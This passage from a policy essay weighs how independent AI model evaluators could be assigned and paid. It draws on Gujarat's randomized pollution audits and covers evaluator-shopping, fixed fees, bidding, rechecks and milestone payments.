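A developer that chooses its own evaluator can sign a contract in time for a release, but a public pool first needs a law, staff and rules for awarding work. Gujarat took three years to put an approved reform into effect, even though it already had auditors, a regulator and a court order requiring audits. Private auditors can also hire specialists and change their methods faster than most government agencies.

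Developers may also give more access to an evaluator they have chosen. A company that shares an unreleased model takes a security risk, as the theft of METR's key showed, and will want to know who is receiving the model. While outside evaluation remains voluntary, a developer that dislikes the evaluator it is assigned can refuse.

Making the developer pay is also fair, because it profits from the model. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues accept that AI companies should arguably pay most of the cost, but warn that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from those companies has a reason to produce favorable assessments.

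The usual reply is that speed and access are worth little if the findings are unreliable. The old audits in Gujarat were cheap and required no new body, but they gave the regulator almost no useful information. A pool doesn't have to be slow once it exists. In Gujarat, software assigns the auditors automatically. A law could require developers to give evaluators access, and a public body could check evaluators' security before any developer needs an evaluator. In September 2026 California passed a law under which a state agency will designate qualified verification organizations, though developers don't have to use them.

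The stronger objection to a pool is the shortage of evaluators. Random assignment works when many auditors can do the same job, but AI evaluators specialize, and assigning a biology team to a test for deception would waste the money. If only two organizations can do a particular test, a developer will soon know both well. The fund would have to match evaluators to subjects and rotate them where it could, so the protection would be weaker than in Gujarat.

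Some safeguards don't need a pool. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, developers to use standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor, and people to wait before moving between developers and auditors. These measures could start now, but developers would still choose their own auditors.

### Whether a fixed fee would work for AI

Auditors in Gujarat knew in advance how many visits they would make and which pollutants they would measure, and a dirty chimney took about as long to measure as a clean one. A fixed fee therefore carried little risk for them. An auditor might still skip the work and invent readings, but a recheck could expose that.

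Some AI tests are similar to chimney readings. Running a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring takes a fairly predictable amount of work, and another evaluator can repeat it. The calculation that New York City requires for hiring tools is even closer. A pool could pay a fixed fee for either kind of test.

Elicitation is different because its length depends on what the evaluator finds. Goyal and colleagues say it is unresolved how much data and computing an auditor needs, so a pool would have little basis for setting a standard price. Paying from a pool removes the evaluator's reason to please the developer, but a fixed fee still gives the evaluator a reason to hurry.

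Asking evaluators to bid a fixed price could make this worse. Suppose three evaluators estimate that a job will take 35, 45 and 55 days, when such jobs take 45 days on average. If each bids its expected cost at $2,000 a day, the most optimistic evaluator wins with a bid of $70,000. It would then have to absorb an average loss of $20,000 or cut the work short. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would not choose on price alone, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

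Rechecking AI evaluations would also cost more than rechecking the Gujarat audits, and the results would be less conclusive. If a pool paid for 30 evaluations a year at $90,000 each, repeating 20% of them would cost $540,000 a year. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model available. If the second team got a higher score, the first team might have been careless, or the second might have had a better idea or more time. Brundage and colleagues point out that small differences in test setup can change the results substantially.

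An accuracy bonus is risky when evaluators are trying to elicit an AI model's abilities. In Gujarat the recheck was a good measure of the truth, but a second team of AI evaluators could miss an ability. Two evaluators who both stopped early could agree and both earn the bonus, while one that found a dangerous ability the second team missed would lose it.

A cheaper recheck would examine the evaluator's work instead of repeating it. A reviewer could read a random sample of transcripts, confirm that the evaluator used the agreed token budget, and rerun the scoring. This would catch invented results and skipped steps, but not unimaginative prompts.

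A pool could also pay auditors in other ways than the fixed fee used in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying at milestones, such as the end of data collection, the delivery of evidence that others can inspect, and the final assessment. The fund would accept the work if qualified people had followed the approved plan and explained any changes. An evaluator would then be paid for careful work even when the answer was inconclusive. If it needed a larger budget, the body that oversees the evaluators would review the request, so the developer could no longer stop the work by declining to pay.
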